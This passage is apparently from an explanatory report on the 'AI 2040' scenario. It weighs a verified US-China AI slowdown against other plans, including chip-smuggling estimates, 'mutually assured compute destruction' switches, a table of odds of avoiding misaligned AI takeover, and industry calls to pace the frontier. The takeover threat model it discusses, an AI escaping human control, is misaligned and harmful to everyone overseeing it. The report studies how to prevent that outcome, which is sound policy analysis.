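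*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an independent report, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still found that states could probably verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special hardware. Verification therefore looks technically feasible, but it might not be ready in time if Kokotajlo's dates are right.

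Smuggling shows how governments can lose track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. In the scenario, though, the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents when the declarations begin, and the plan tolerates 1% of them being hidden. That is 2.8 million, more than Epoch AI's highest estimate.

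A secret project might still win with that 1% of the world's chips. Kokotajlo guesses that research goes about three times slower with a tenth of the chips. If a leading company with a tenth of the world's chips could go from automated research to superintelligence in a year, a secret project with 1% would need about three. The team's calculation gives more than a decade, according to Astral Codex Ten, but the agreement has to last about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. The secret project could also use everything that honest projects publish.

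Uncertainty about how much research depends on chips also makes the speed of an intelligence explosion hard to predict. If chips tightly limit research, a small secret project makes no progress, but an explosion on a fixed supply of chips is also less likely. If good ideas can replace chips, the explosion is more dangerous and inspectors are more likely to miss the project that causes it.

### What happens if the agreement collapses

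A long slowdown creates a danger that Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". Companies keep building data centres during the agreement, so if it fails, the race restarts with far more computing power. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 200 times as many as in 2029. By Kokotajlo's rule, research would go about 13 times faster, and an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take four weeks.

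The proposed answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could trigger switches that destroy the other's new data centres. In case someone has tampered with the switches, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would destroy the machines before the rival could take them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the alternative might be missiles fired at data centres on home soil, which could start a world war.

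This would remove the extra chips, but not what researchers had learned since the agreement began. It would also give each government a way to wreck much of the other's economy, which by then would run on these machines. Kokotajlo says the switches are a last resort and that the plan could work without them, but with greater risk.

The agreement might also expire. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who wrote parts of the scenario, notes that New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, ran out in 2026 and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. He considers expiry the biggest danger of going too slowly.

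Reaching an agreement may be harder than enforcing it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This objection is serious as long as American leaders think they can win the race and stay in control afterwards. If they came to share Kokotajlo's fear that even the winner would lose control, the lead would be worth much less to them. Richard Ngo thinks the team strengthens the case for racing by talking so much about a race with China, and Kokotajlo concedes that Ngo may be right.

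### The other plans and their odds

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with other courses the United States could take. The middle columns of the table give Eli Lifland's median estimates if the country tries each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' odds that each plan happens, as Hamamoto reports them.

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Odds that it happens |
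|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and uses the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
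| S | Countries halt frontier development indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. Kokotajlo became slightly more optimistic after the Hugging Face attack. The Lawfare host said in August that Kokotajlo had raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his probability for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo still doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan he recommends.

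These numbers come fairly close to his 70%. If Plan A has an 18% chance and a 15% risk, Plan D has a 20% chance and a 90% risk, and everything else carries the roughly 70% risk he assigns to Plan C, the total risk is 64%. His 15% for Plan A may be optimistic, however, since the authors' estimates of a misaligned takeover under that plan range from 19% to 30%.

### His call for a shutdown

In mid-September Kokotajlo called for essentially shutting down AI development, which sounds more like Plan S than Plan A. In Plan S, people keep using existing models but nobody trains more capable ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement of this kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research.

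*AI 2040* says that Plan S might be better than Plan A, but it favors Plan A because it predicts that a shutdown would collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would have had only weaker AI to study in the meantime, so the race would restart with less progress on alignment.

Kokotajlo's call for a shutdown is consistent with Plan A, which also begins with a pause on training, if he wants development to stop now and resume slowly under inspection, but not if he now wants an indefinite halt. His other statements fit the first reading better. He told Lawfare in August that he wants people to build superintelligence eventually, and two weeks after the shutdown call he asked senators for much less, a cut in the computing power that companies use for AI research. But people who hear only "shutdown" would probably not imagine Plan A, in which the economy grows by about 50% in 2032.

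### The case against pausing

Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which fits his view that an early intelligence explosion is unlikely. On that view, a pause now would probably use up time and political support well before the danger arrived. The AI Futures Project partly agrees, because it thinks extra time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when more capable AI can help with alignment.

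Waiting is risky because the late stage might last only months, while governments need a year or more to trace chips and install equipment. They could prepare now and pause later. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The nine-month rule is another possible compromise. It would hold companies back a lot if Kokotajlo is right about the speed of AI progress, but only a little if AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old model would then be nearly as good as a new one.

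A pause also delays AI's benefits. Dario Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that his team are "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, the pause delays AI as good as the top experts by about five years, from late 2030 to 2035. Only superintelligence is delayed by nine years. If AI would end a disease that kills a million people a year, a five-year delay would mean five million more deaths. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million people on average, so the pause would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk that much.

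However, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Hamamoto, doubts that the promised growth of 50% in a single year is realistic. If he is right because AI is less powerful than the authors expect, people would lose less by waiting, but going ahead would also be less dangerous.

Plan A would also give governments a great deal of power. They would control the supply of chips, decide how capable AI may become and hold switches that could destroy it. Kokotajlo replies that published research lets courts, legislators and rival companies see what officials and developers are doing. Publicity makes abuse easier to detect, but someone still has to be strong enough to stop it. His team admits that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a fixed limit on computing power would apply to every company equally. Cruder rules may therefore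 be safer, even if they prevent some useful research.

### Christiano's narrower pause

Paul Christiano proposes pausing work on algorithms until model weights and research secrets are secure. This would require much less than Plan A, since it needs no treaty and has a clear end point. It would also delay the algorithmic improvements that drive a software-only intelligence explosion.

Companies could still buy more chips, so computing power would keep building up during the pause. Christiano's proposal also conflicts with Plan A over secrecy, because he wants companies to guard the research that Plan A would have them publish. Secrecy makes more sense before an agreement exists, when a stolen algorithm could help a rival win. Once a verified agreement limits everyone's training, publishing is less dangerous. Good security also would not make a model aligned, and a company that met his condition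 in 2027 could immediately resume racing.

### What companies and governments had done by December 2026

In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging.

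On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead, which gives Amodei a possible selfish motive but doesn't make the proposal wrong. OpenAI has since written that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace.

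All of these are statements. The United States and China held a summit on 24 September, but by early December it had not led to the chip declarations and mutual inspections that Plan A begins with. The US government did act in June, when it ordered two Anthropic models withdrawn, but the order did not limit research inside the company.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles include outside evaluators with access like an employee's and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The speed limit is the principle closest to what Kokotajlo wants. Voluntary steps count for more than essays, but Anthropic can reverse them, and they don't bind OpenAI or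 anyone else.

METR found that progress at Anthropic was still accelerating in October, but that was only weeks after the first essay, too soon for a change of policy to have had much effect. If Anthropic has really slowed down, METR should be able to measure the difference in 2027.
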